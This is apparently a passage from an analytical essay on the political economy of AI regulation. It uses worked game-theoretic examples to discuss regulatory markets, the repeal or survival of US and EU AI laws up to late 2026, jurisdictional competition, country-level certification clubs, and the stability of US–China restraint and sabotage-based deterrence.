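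The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies were paid by the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 crisis. Suppose strict oversight costs a private regulator 3 in extra work and lost clients, and its licence is worth 20. It will be strict only if the chance of losing the licence for being lax is above 15%. The government therefore has to detect lax regulators often enough, and be willing to close one even if it oversees an important company.

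An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that better incentives can help. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. But measuring pollution is far easier than measuring whether an AI system might escape control, and Hadfield and Clark's scheme needs a government that can tell good AI oversight from bad.

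Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets suit every case. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably have to buy these services.

### What happened to the laws

The record since 2023 includes many reversals:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| **US executive order on AI (October 2023)** | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| **California SB 1047 (2024)** | The governor vetoed it |
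| **Colorado AI Act (2024)** | The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
| **EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses (2024)** | The EU postponed them in July 2026 |
| **California SB 53 (2025)** | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act (2025)** | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| **Utah HB 286 (2026)** | Died in the state senate |
| **Connecticut SB 5 (2026)** | The governor signed it |

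Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it about fifteen months later, on the first day of his second term. He didn't need approval from Congress or a court, which is why an executive order is a poor way to make a lasting promise.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, which relies mainly on disclosure and has much smaller penalties.

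The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, six days before most of them would have begun. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so the delay may reflect slow rule-making more than lobbying. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate images, and it did not postpone the duties that apply to developers of general-purpose models.

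In Colorado, xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's AI law. Before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the senate majority leader that it was "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

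The laws that have lasted, such as SB 53, mostly require developers to disclose what they do. Measures that would have constrained developers more have tended to fail or be scaled back. This fits the idea that stricter rules attract more opposition. But there are too few cases to establish a pattern, and the Utah bill was itself mainly about disclosure.

Attempts to override state laws have had less success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan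 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposed a freeze of that length because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). By the end of November, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

The two House members' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would at first have barred new state rules on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. The difference affects how long rules are likely to last. If a federal law and a state law each have a 20% chance of repeal in a given period, and the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 4%. If a federal law replaces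 all state laws, developers have only one law to defeat. Industry groups reply that separate state rules are costly to follow and sometimes conflict.

### The elections of November 2026

AI was a major issue in the 2026 congressional elections, and groups on both sides of the regulation debate spent heavily. According to NDTV Profit, Public First, which favors stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported.

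These success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund did the same. All 74 of the fund's candidates who were clear or likely favorites won, compared with 10 of 18 in competitive races. White concludes that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

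Lobbying also works by frightening legislators who have not yet voted. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in June after Leading the Future contributed $8 million toward defeating him, even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. But other legislators who wrote AI bills won their races. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law, won seats in Congress. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, four months after the White House opposed his bill.

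Bores's defeat also cost the winning side funding. After OpenAI employees protested, the company's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. He had already given the group $25 million.

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That could make abandoning safety rules more politically damaging, as Fearon's argument requires. However, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasizes opposition to data centers, the large computing facilities that AI needs. A voter who dislikes a nearby data center may have no view on how developers should test their models, and a legislator could satisfy that voter without regulating the race.

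The new majorities do not guarantee a strict federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate. They need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so any law will need Republican support. A law with that support will probably be harder to repeal after the next election than a law only one party wanted.

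### Do large developers want rules that shut out rivals?

Companies sometimes lobby for regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek it because it protects them from competition. Compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A safety program that costs $10 million a year would take 20% of the revenue of a developer with $50 million in annual revenue, but about 0.015% for one with $65 billion. Han warns in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) that heavy regulation could leave a few big companies in control of the market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how captured regulators can also write rules that hinder imports and favor local companies.

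The reply is that when a rule binds everyone, a careful company need not fear that a careless one will overtake it. As in the earlier games, a developer can gain from such a rule without excluding anyone.

A rule's design gives some indication of a company's motive for supporting it. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would prefer rules that apply to everyone. SB 53 instead places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act covers only those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that can pay for training on that scale can probably afford to write a safety plan. Such thresholds do not protect a challenger just large enough to cross them, and the details of audit or licence rules could still favor companies that helped write them.

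The division within the industry also counts against the simplest version of Stigler's argument. If strict rules mainly protected the leaders, OpenAI's president would have had little reason to give $25 million to a group that opposes them. But a rule can benefit one leading company more than another, and a company may support regulation in general while fighting the bill that would hurt it most.

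A rule is not harmful just because some of its supporters have selfish motives. The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. A legislature can judge a rule by whether it reduces danger enough to justify the competition it removes. This judgment is hardest when a rule clearly reduces both danger and competition. For example, a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download would make it harder for people to remove the models' safeguards, but it would also free the leading companies from some of their cheapest competitors.

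## Do strict rules drive developers elsewhere?

A strict rule that survives politically can still fail if developers move their work abroad or stop selling in the country that passed it. Other governments may encourage them to move by offering weaker rules. This creates a game between jurisdictions in which each sets a standard, and developers then choose where to build, where to sell and whether to comply.

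### Comply, evade or withdraw

Lancieri and colleagues describe three ways a company can respond to a strict rule. It can comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still selling to customers in the strict one. If the company evades the rule, the government can tolerate this or extend its law to what the company does abroad.

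Let V be what a developer would earn from a model in a jurisdiction that had no rule. Complying costs C, and waiting for the required tests costs D in lost sales. Evading the rule costs E, which includes expected penalties and the expense of moving work abroad. The developer complies when

$$C+D<V \quad\text{and}\quad C+D<E.$$

If a model would earn $2 billion in the EU, and compliance and delay would cost $300 million each, the developer will comply as long as evading the rule would cost more than $600 million. In a country where the model would earn only $100 million, the same rule would lead the developer to withdraw or evade it. A small country can avoid this by copying a rule that developers already follow elsewhere, because complying then adds almost no cost.

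### The temptation to undercut

Suppose AI development is worth 6 in jobs and tax revenue, and two countries each host half of it. If all development took place under weak rules, each country would suffer an expected harm of 2, wherever the developers were. If only part of it did, the harm would be proportionally smaller. A country with weaker rules than the other attracts some of the other's developers. The table shows one country's payoffs, depending on how many developers would move.

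| | All would move | 40% would move | 20% would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undercuts alone** | 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| **Both strict** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both weak** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Stays strict alone** | −2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

If all developers would move, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that weakens its rules while the other stays strict gains 3 in jobs and tax revenue and suffers 2 in harm, so it comes out 1 ahead if it ignores the 2 in harm it causes its neighbor. If 40% would move, the game is a stag hunt, in which neither country wants to weaken its rules first but each would follow the other. If only 20% would move, each country does best to stay strict whatever the other does.

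A small country may be more tempted to loosen its rules, because it can gain a large industry while most of the harm falls on others. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The companies brought jobs and exports, which encouraged Ireland to make its terms even more favorable, while much of the harm fell on other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives.

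The best-known debate about undercutting concerns American company law. A company can register in any state, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders, even if it does all its business elsewhere. States began competing for registrations, and the fees they bring, in the late nineteenth century. New Jersey led until it tightened its law in 1913, after which Delaware took over. William Cary argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by favoring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies whose managers could cheat them, so managers who needed capital had reason to choose a state whose law served shareholders well.

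Winter's argument is weaker for AI safety. Investors can protect themselves by paying less for a share, but people outside the company who might be harmed by its AI have no such protection.

### How strict rules can spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules can spread instead of driving companies away, which he called the "California effect". California has often set stricter environmental standards than other states. Its market is too large for most manufacturers to abandon, and making one product for the whole country can be cheaper than making two, so some apply California's standard nationwide.

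In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) extends this idea to the EU and calls it the "Brussels effect". The effect requires a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, and a willingness to set strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers rather than capital, and companies must find it impractical to follow different standards in different places.

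Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for cases where companies voluntarily follow an EU rule worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C charging for iPhones worldwide after the EU required it. Companies that do this may then lobby their own governments to adopt the rule, so that domestic competitors face the same costs. If the governments agree, the effect becomes de jure.

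Evidence from other industries gives limited support to the fear that countries will widely undercut each other's rules. According to Bradford, companies have not moved in large numbers to countries with weak pollution rules, though there are some exceptions. The introductory essay to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of studies on globalization, reports that countries' rules often stayed different from one another and sometimes became stricter.

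One likely reason is that pollution control is a small part of most companies' costs. A rule that delays an AI model by several months could be much more expensive if being first is valuable, so developers might have more reason to move than manufacturers did.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

The EU has a large market and can impose substantial fines, but its regulators may lack the technical expertise to judge a developer's safety work. It has also postponed some of its strict AI rules, which makes its willingness to enforce them less certain.

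Whether it makes sense for a company to offer a separate version of an AI product in the EU depends on the rule. A company can add a label or block certain answers for European users alone at little cost. If a rule affected how it trained a model, it might have to train a second one to keep offering a less strict version elsewhere. If the second model would cost $500 million, and selling the stricter version everywhere would reduce profits outside the EU by $200 million, the company would adopt the EU rule worldwide. If it could comply by adding a $5 million filter for European users, it would keep two versions.

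Before the AI Act became law, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) tentatively predicted that parts of it would spread through both companies and other countries' laws. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues, who are more pessimistic still, think governments care too much about AI to let foreign rules dominate. They expect rules to differ from place to place, with occasional cooperation between countries that have similar interests.

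Foreign rules can still spread to countries whose governments want independence. If the EU requires a safety test and another country does not, a company can satisfy both by running the test. This approach fails when one country requires what another forbids, or when a country demands that companies keep data within its borders. The pessimistic prediction therefore seems stronger for rules on content and data than for safety testing.

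### Rules on sale and rules on development

A government can regulate what a company offers customers or how it builds its systems. Market access gives the government considerable leverage over sales, because customers stay where they are even if the company moves, but much less over development.

The AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they sell there or their systems affect the EU market, but it may still leave gaps. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, yet Lancieri and colleagues note that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training abroad. Companies may therefore have a reason to train outside the EU. Google did something similar with Google Books, scanning the books in the United States, where copyright law was more favorable, while letting Europeans use the service.

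A government can narrow this gap by allowing the sale of a model only if the developer followed certain rules while building it. Bradford notes that earlier scholars thought the California effect rarely worked for such production standards, but argues that the Brussels effect has a wider reach. To enforce such rules for AI, a regulator would need evidence of what happened during training, which it cannot get just by testing the finished product.

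Even this would not cover a model that a developer never sells. A company could use its most capable model internally to speed up its research and sell only a weaker one in the EU, so it would lose no sales if the EU banned the stronger model from the market. Many laws also exempt military uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur across the countries it studies.

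The country where a developer is based has more control over internal use, because it can inspect offices and data centers and punish executives. Lancieri and colleagues argue that companies that depend on large physical assets find it harder to evade rules. A developer cannot easily move a data center, though it can build the next one abroad.

Governments can respond by regulating what their own companies do in other countries. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities use a warrant to obtain data that American companies store abroad. A similar rule for AI could apply to an American developer's training runs anywhere in the world. To escape it, the developer would have to move the company as well as its computers.

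The governments that host the leading developers have the most control over development, but they also stand to lose the most jobs and tax revenue if those developers leave.

### What companies and governments have done

Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta both declined to release new AI models in the EU in 2024. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025. These cases show that regulation can delay products, but they are weak evidence that safety rules would drive developers out permanently, since neither dispute was mainly about safety testing.

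A delay that affects only European customers also does little to slow the race between developers, because a company that releases a model on schedule everywhere else still has most of the advantage of being first.

Some evidence suggests that companies accept EU rules instead of leaving. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes how to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. When a company sells the same model elsewhere, other countries may also get some of the benefits of testing it for the EU. But several signatories already had safety policies, so it is hard to know how much the EU changed. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* considered it too soon to tell whether the Act had set a worldwide standard, and argued that the theory of a Brussels effect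 may overestimate the Act's influence.

American states have also copied one another, though not always by making their rules stricter. New York's governor presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework when she signed it, but the final law's maximum penalties were a tenth of those the legislature had approved. New York moved closer to California partly by weakening its own bill. Pressure from industry may have contributed to this as much as competition between the states.

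There is little evidence that safety rules cause developers to relocate. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after California passed SB 53. But that law is too mild to be a strong test, since publishing a safety framework costs far less than moving a company. The EU is not a strong test either, because most of the largest developers already did their main work elsewhere.

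Governments have been much more willing to cite foreign competition when loosening rules. Lancieri and colleagues write that a 2024 report commissioned by the president of the European Commission criticized the AI Act and the EU's privacy law as obstacles to competing in AI, and that technology companies cited foreign competition when pressing California's governor to veto SB 1047. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes similar arguments from the White House, OpenAI and Google, and notes that Vice President Vance warned European governments against regulation that might slow AI development.

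Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that a country that deregulates will not keep its lead for long, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that good regulation can help companies innovate, and that weak rules expose every country to attacks and accidents.

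If Abiri is right, a government would do better to keep its rules even if others abandoned theirs, so it would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. However, some of his evidence that regulation helps innovation comes from voluntary guidelines and regulatory sandboxes for financial companies. These are much less restrictive than a rule that delays the training of a powerful model. A government might also value a lead of only a few months if it expected a decisive breakthrough in that time.

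### Clubs that penalize outsiders

Countries that fear being undercut can act together to make weak rules less profitable. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed this for climate policy, where each country would like the others to pay for reducing emissions. Club members would set a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members.

Without a penalty for staying out, large agreements are unstable in Nordhaus's model. As more countries join, each member has to do more, so a country saves more by leaving while still benefiting from the others' efforts. If all countries are identical, a stable agreement has only two or three members. In his simulation of 15 countries and regions, none joins when the penalty, a tariff on non-members, is zero.

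A modest tariff changes the result. Suppose all other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining with no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion with a 4% tariff, because it would benefit from charging the tariff instead of having to pay it.

A stricter standard can achieve less than a looser one if it is too expensive to meet. In Nordhaus's simulation with moderate tariffs, the club achieves a lower average carbon price worldwide when it aims for $100 a ton than when it aims for $50, because most countries would rather pay the tariff than meet the higher price. The simulation assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus acknowledges that the plan would require changes to trade law.

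A club's threat to ban unsafe AI might be harder to believe than a threat to charge a tariff. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff makes the country that charges it richer, so members want to enforce the penalty. A ban on a popular AI product would hurt a member's own consumers. Members could instead charge a tariff on AI services from outside the club, but then the unsafe systems would still be on sale.

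### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar plan for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum safety standards and show that it could enforce them. Its own regulators would oversee its developers, which would reduce the risk of trade secrets reaching foreign rivals.

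Certified countries would use access to their product markets to influence AI development. They would ban imports of any product whose supply chain used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries. The standards could require licences for developing powerful models as well as selling them, and for running large data centers.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that let in banned products would lose access to the other members' markets. Punishing a violation normally takes effort, so each country would prefer that others do it. Under this plan, enforcement would be the default, and countries would have to act together to avoid it. But if a country with an important market left, others might follow.

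The plan would be hard to carry out. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they cannot tell from a machine part whether an engineer used uncertified AI to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also limit their plan to civilian AI, which leaves out the military systems that rival states may be most reluctant to restrict.

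Some of the necessary institutions already exist in other fields, where networks of national accreditation bodies help countries recognize each other's certificates. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says these networks still have to be extended to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership in them as one measure of a country's ability to cooperate on AI. Certifying a whole country would be a larger step, because someone would have to judge whether its government enforces its laws.

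### When is a club's market large enough?

Suppose a developer outside the club earns V from sales worldwide, and the club accounts for a share m of those earnings. Following the club's rules would cost C, including delay. Ignoring them would give the developer an extra benefit of X, for example from using an untested model in its own research. If the club can detect violations and would exclude the developer completely, it complies when

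$$m>\frac{C+X}{V}.$$

With V at 10 and C at 3, the club needs the following share of the market:

| Extra benefit from ignoring the rules (X) | Share of the market needed |
|---|---|
| **0** | More than 30% |
| **2** | More than 50% |
| **5** | More than 80% |
| **8** | No share is enough |

The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output and the EU roughly a sixth. If AI sales were divided the same way, the EU alone would be too small a market even in the first row, but the EU and the United States together would be large enough. In the second row, they would need several more countries to join them, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada. In the last row, the developer would rather give up every customer in the world than follow the rules.

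Export controls could reduce the market share a club needs. If losing access to chips would cost the developer 4, the club in the third row would need more than 40% of the market instead of 80%. Stricter rules would increase the share needed. If the cost of compliance rose from 3 to 6, the share needed in the first row would double to 60%, so a club with half the market would lose the developer's cooperation.

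A club only slightly larger than necessary would also depend heavily on its biggest members. If the club in the second row had 53% of the market and the EU left, its share would fall to about 36%. The developer would then stop following the rules, and the remaining members would have to either do without its products or allow unsafe ones in. The EU might stay because it would lose the safety the club had provided if it left. It could also threaten to leave unless the others agreed to weaker rules.

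## Can rival states hold one another to limits?

A club of countries can pressure a foreign developer by threatening its sales, but it has much less power over a rival government. The United States and China both have large home markets and nuclear weapons, and no court can fine either of them. Any limit they accept on AI has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must expect to do worse by breaking the limit or staying out of it.

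### How many states will join?

The economist Scott Barrett worked out how many states can sustain an agreement on mutual restraint in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Suppose there are ten states, and one that holds back loses 10 points, but its restraint gives every state 3, including itself and those that do nothing. A state that holds back alone therefore has a net loss of 7.

| States that hold back | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
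|---|---|---|
| **3** | −1 | 9 |
| **4** | 2 | 12 |
| **5** | 5 | 15 |
| **10** | 20 | – |

If only three states joined the agreement, each would lose 1, so they would do better to give it up. If four joined, each would gain 2, and none would want to leave, because the other three would then stop and everyone would get 0. A fifth state would get 12 by staying outside and 5 by joining, so it would stay outside. The stable number of members is therefore four, the smallest whole number above 10/3, which is the cost divided by the benefit. With four members, the ten states would gain 80 in total, compared with 200 if all ten joined.

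Barrett finds that large agreements tend to be stable only when they achieve little. If each state's restraint cost it 149 and gave every state 1, an agreement among 150 states would hold, but each would gain only 1. If restraint instead cost 10 and gave every state 3, each state would gain 440 if all 150 took part, but only four would join. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists had based this pessimistic view on particular formulas for costs and benefits, so it may not apply to every problem.

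In Barrett's model, the difficulty is getting states to join, not getting members to comply. A member can do no more harm by breaking the agreement than by leaving it, so a threat that prevents departures also prevents breaches. This depends on all states being able to see what the others do. If one of the four members cheated in secret, its payoff would be 9 instead of 2, and the other three would each lose 1 without knowing why.

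The number of states may matter less in AI, where two countries lead the field. Barrett shows that two patient states can always sustain restraint in his model, though not by threatening to race forever after a breach. Both would be better off forgiving the breach and starting again, so neither would believe the threat. A strategy called Getting Even avoids this problem by having the state that cheated hold back for one round while the other races. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for defecting alone, 3 for joint cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone), the state that cheated gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 in each round. The other state gets 5 in the second round, so it has no reason to forgive the breach early.

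### What made the Montreal Protocol work

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that stay out. In the ten-state example, a state always gains 7 by staying outside a group that would continue without it. A trade penalty worth more than 7 would therefore bring in all ten.

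Barrett notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty. But he thinks the Montreal Protocol dealt with an easier problem. Protecting the ozone layer was worth so much more than the cost of replacing the chemicals that every industrial country would have banned them even if no other country did. The treaty mainly had to bring in poorer countries, which needed financial help, and stop production from moving to countries outside it.

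AI would be a similar problem only if governments thought it so dangerous that they would stop developing it even if a rival continued. In Grace's arms race example, that required a chance of destruction above 90%. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the banned products, but a state that wants superintelligence for military power may see no substitute for it.

### When one state can undo everyone's restraint

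In Barrett's model, each state's restraint does some good whatever the others do. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe everywhere, restraint by nine states would achieve little while a tenth kept trying to build one.

Suppose restraint still costs each state 10, but gives each 30 if all ten hold back and nothing otherwise. If all ten hold back, each nets 20. A state that leaves ends the agreement and gets 0, so no state can benefit from the others' restraint without contributing. The agreement can now include all ten states, but each has to trust all the others. If the other nine decide independently, a state should hold back only if it thinks each of them is at least 89% likely to do the same. With only two states, a probability of one in three is enough.

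The agreement fails if the gain from racing alone is large enough. If a state could gain 25 by racing while the others held back, it would do better to race than to take the 20 from joint restraint, however much it trusted the others. The outcome depends on how much a lead is worth and whether a state could get one before the others responded.

### The secret sprint

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes that no treaty limiting AI could survive the temptation to break it. In "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and that an authoritarian state could use it to conquer the world. A state that had signed a treaty could therefore gain this advantage by secretly racing to superintelligence, and its rival,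 fearing this, would have to race too.

Getting Even does not solve this problem, because the winner of the sprint would have no reason to accept punishment. Nuclear arms treaties were easier to sustain in this respect, because a few hidden missiles would not have let either superpower disarm the other, and a cheat still had to fear retaliation.

The argument is weaker if the sprint itself is dangerous. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 10 and catastrophe −90, a state facing a 5% risk of losing control had an expected payoff of 5 from building alone, −4.5 from an open race and 0 from a joint pause. If discovery leads to an open race, a secret sprint is worth starting only if its chance of finishing undetected is above about 47%. If the risk of losing control is above 10%, the sprint is not worth starting even if secrecy is certain. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute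 similarly argues that racing makes sense only if someone can win, and notes that Aschenbrenner himself calls the control of much smarter AI systems an unsolved problem.

Aschenbrenner replies that a lead also makes the race safer. Each extra month would give the leader more time for safety work, and he thinks the greatest risks come from a close race. This supports a large lead over a small one, but it doesn't show that a large lead is better than an agreement. The argument also depends on the leader using its lead for safety work, which it may not do if it fears that the other side has a secret project.

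### Would a lead last?

The objection also assumes that a short lead can become permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses a model of two economies to examine when this could happen. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. Imitation and the slow pace of investment counteract this feedback.

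Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions about the strength of these forces, and the outcomes fell into two groups. Either the follower catches up, or even a modest lead grows until the follower can no longer compete. Much depends on which force is stronger. For example, a 10% lead that shrinks by a fifth every year falls to about 3% after five years, while one that grows by a fifth every year reaches about 25%.

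These results partially support Aschenbrenner's argument. A lead can become permanent even if AI never improves itself in a runaway "intelligence explosion". But without one, the leader has to use its AI throughout the economy and build a great deal of hardware, which would be hard to hide, so a secret sprint would probably need an intelligence explosion to succeed. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that its owners keep control of it, so it leaves out the main danger of sprinting, which is losing that control.

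Even if a huge lead in AI made a state economically dominant, it still could not safely invade a nuclear power. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons at once, with a plan it could never test in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates that even an attack with swarms of tiny drones might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

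If Fearon is right, a state gains less by cheating than Aschenbrenner thinks, so an agreement is easier to sustain. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it may attack first.

### Risk-taking by leaders and followers

A lead also affects how much risk each side accepts during the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models this kind of competition over time. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), it combines older models of nuclear arms races and patent races. The arms-race models contribute the security dilemma, in which a state weighs greater power against the risk of catastrophe, and the patent-race models contribute uncertain progress and an advantage for whoever finishes first.

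A made-up example shows why a state's position matters in such a race. A state gets 10 for winning and −10 for losing, and both states get −90 if there is a catastrophe. Cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by up to 30 percentage points, but adds a risk of catastrophe.

| Chance of winning if careful | Chance if it cuts corners | Largest added risk it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 40% | 6.8% |
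| **50%** | 80% | 6.3% |
| **90%** | 100% | 2.0% |

The state that is far ahead is the most careful, because it has little left to gain. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead is good for safety. But the state that is far behind is willing to take more than three times as much risk as the leader, and a catastrophe would harm both. A larger lead can therefore make the leader more careful without making the race safer overall.

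### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot trust a treaty might try to deter each other with threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, physically attack data centers. A state that expects this sabotage will not make the attempt.

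Root's model is less reassuring because its equilibrium is mutual sabotage, which leaves both states worse off. They have even more reason to sabotage each other if a breakthrough in AGI might make "wonder weapons" possible. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, propose sabotage as a threat that succeeds if nobody has to carry it out.

A threat of sabotage can prevent a race or start a fight, depending partly on how much the sabotage would harm the attacker. Suppose state A is considering a bid for dominance that, if it succeeded, would leave A 10 better off and state B 10 worse off. If it failed, A would be 5 worse off. An attack by B would have a 70% chance of stopping the bid. If A expects an attack, the bid's expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so A does not try.

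A will expect an attack only if B would want to carry it out. An attack that stops the bid 70% of the time spares B an average loss of 7, so the threat is believable if B would lose less than 7 from the attack and any retaliation. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat fails this test, because neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons.

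Sabotage can also do too little harm to the attacker. From the outside, a bid for dominance may look like an ordinary commercial data center. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular center is part of a bid, attacking it saves B 2.1 on average. If B loses less than that by attacking, it will attack a center that is probably harmless. In this example, the threat keeps the peace only if B would lose between 2.1 and 7 by attacking. With untraceable cyberattacks, B may well lose less than 2.1, which would lead to something like Root's mutual sabotage.

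Defending data centers can prevent needless attacks, but it can also weaken deterrence. Mueller lists defense as one way to discourage preventive attacks, along with threats of retaliation and offers of reassurance. If stronger defenses cut the chance of a successful attack from 70% to 50%, B has less reason to attack a harmless center. But A's bid for dominance would then be worth 2.5 even if B attacked, so the threat of attack would no longer deter A.

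If B could reliably tell a commercial center from a bid for dominance, it would never attack a commercial center by mistake, and its threat to attack would be believable whenever the attack cost less than 7. Monitoring could therefore make deterrence safer even without a treaty.

Timing works against deterrence. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower that acts while the gap is still small has a much better chance of stopping the leader. The follower therefore has reason to attack early, when it knows least about what the leader is doing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes another danger, in which a state releases an unfinished and unsafe system because it fears its rival will do so first.

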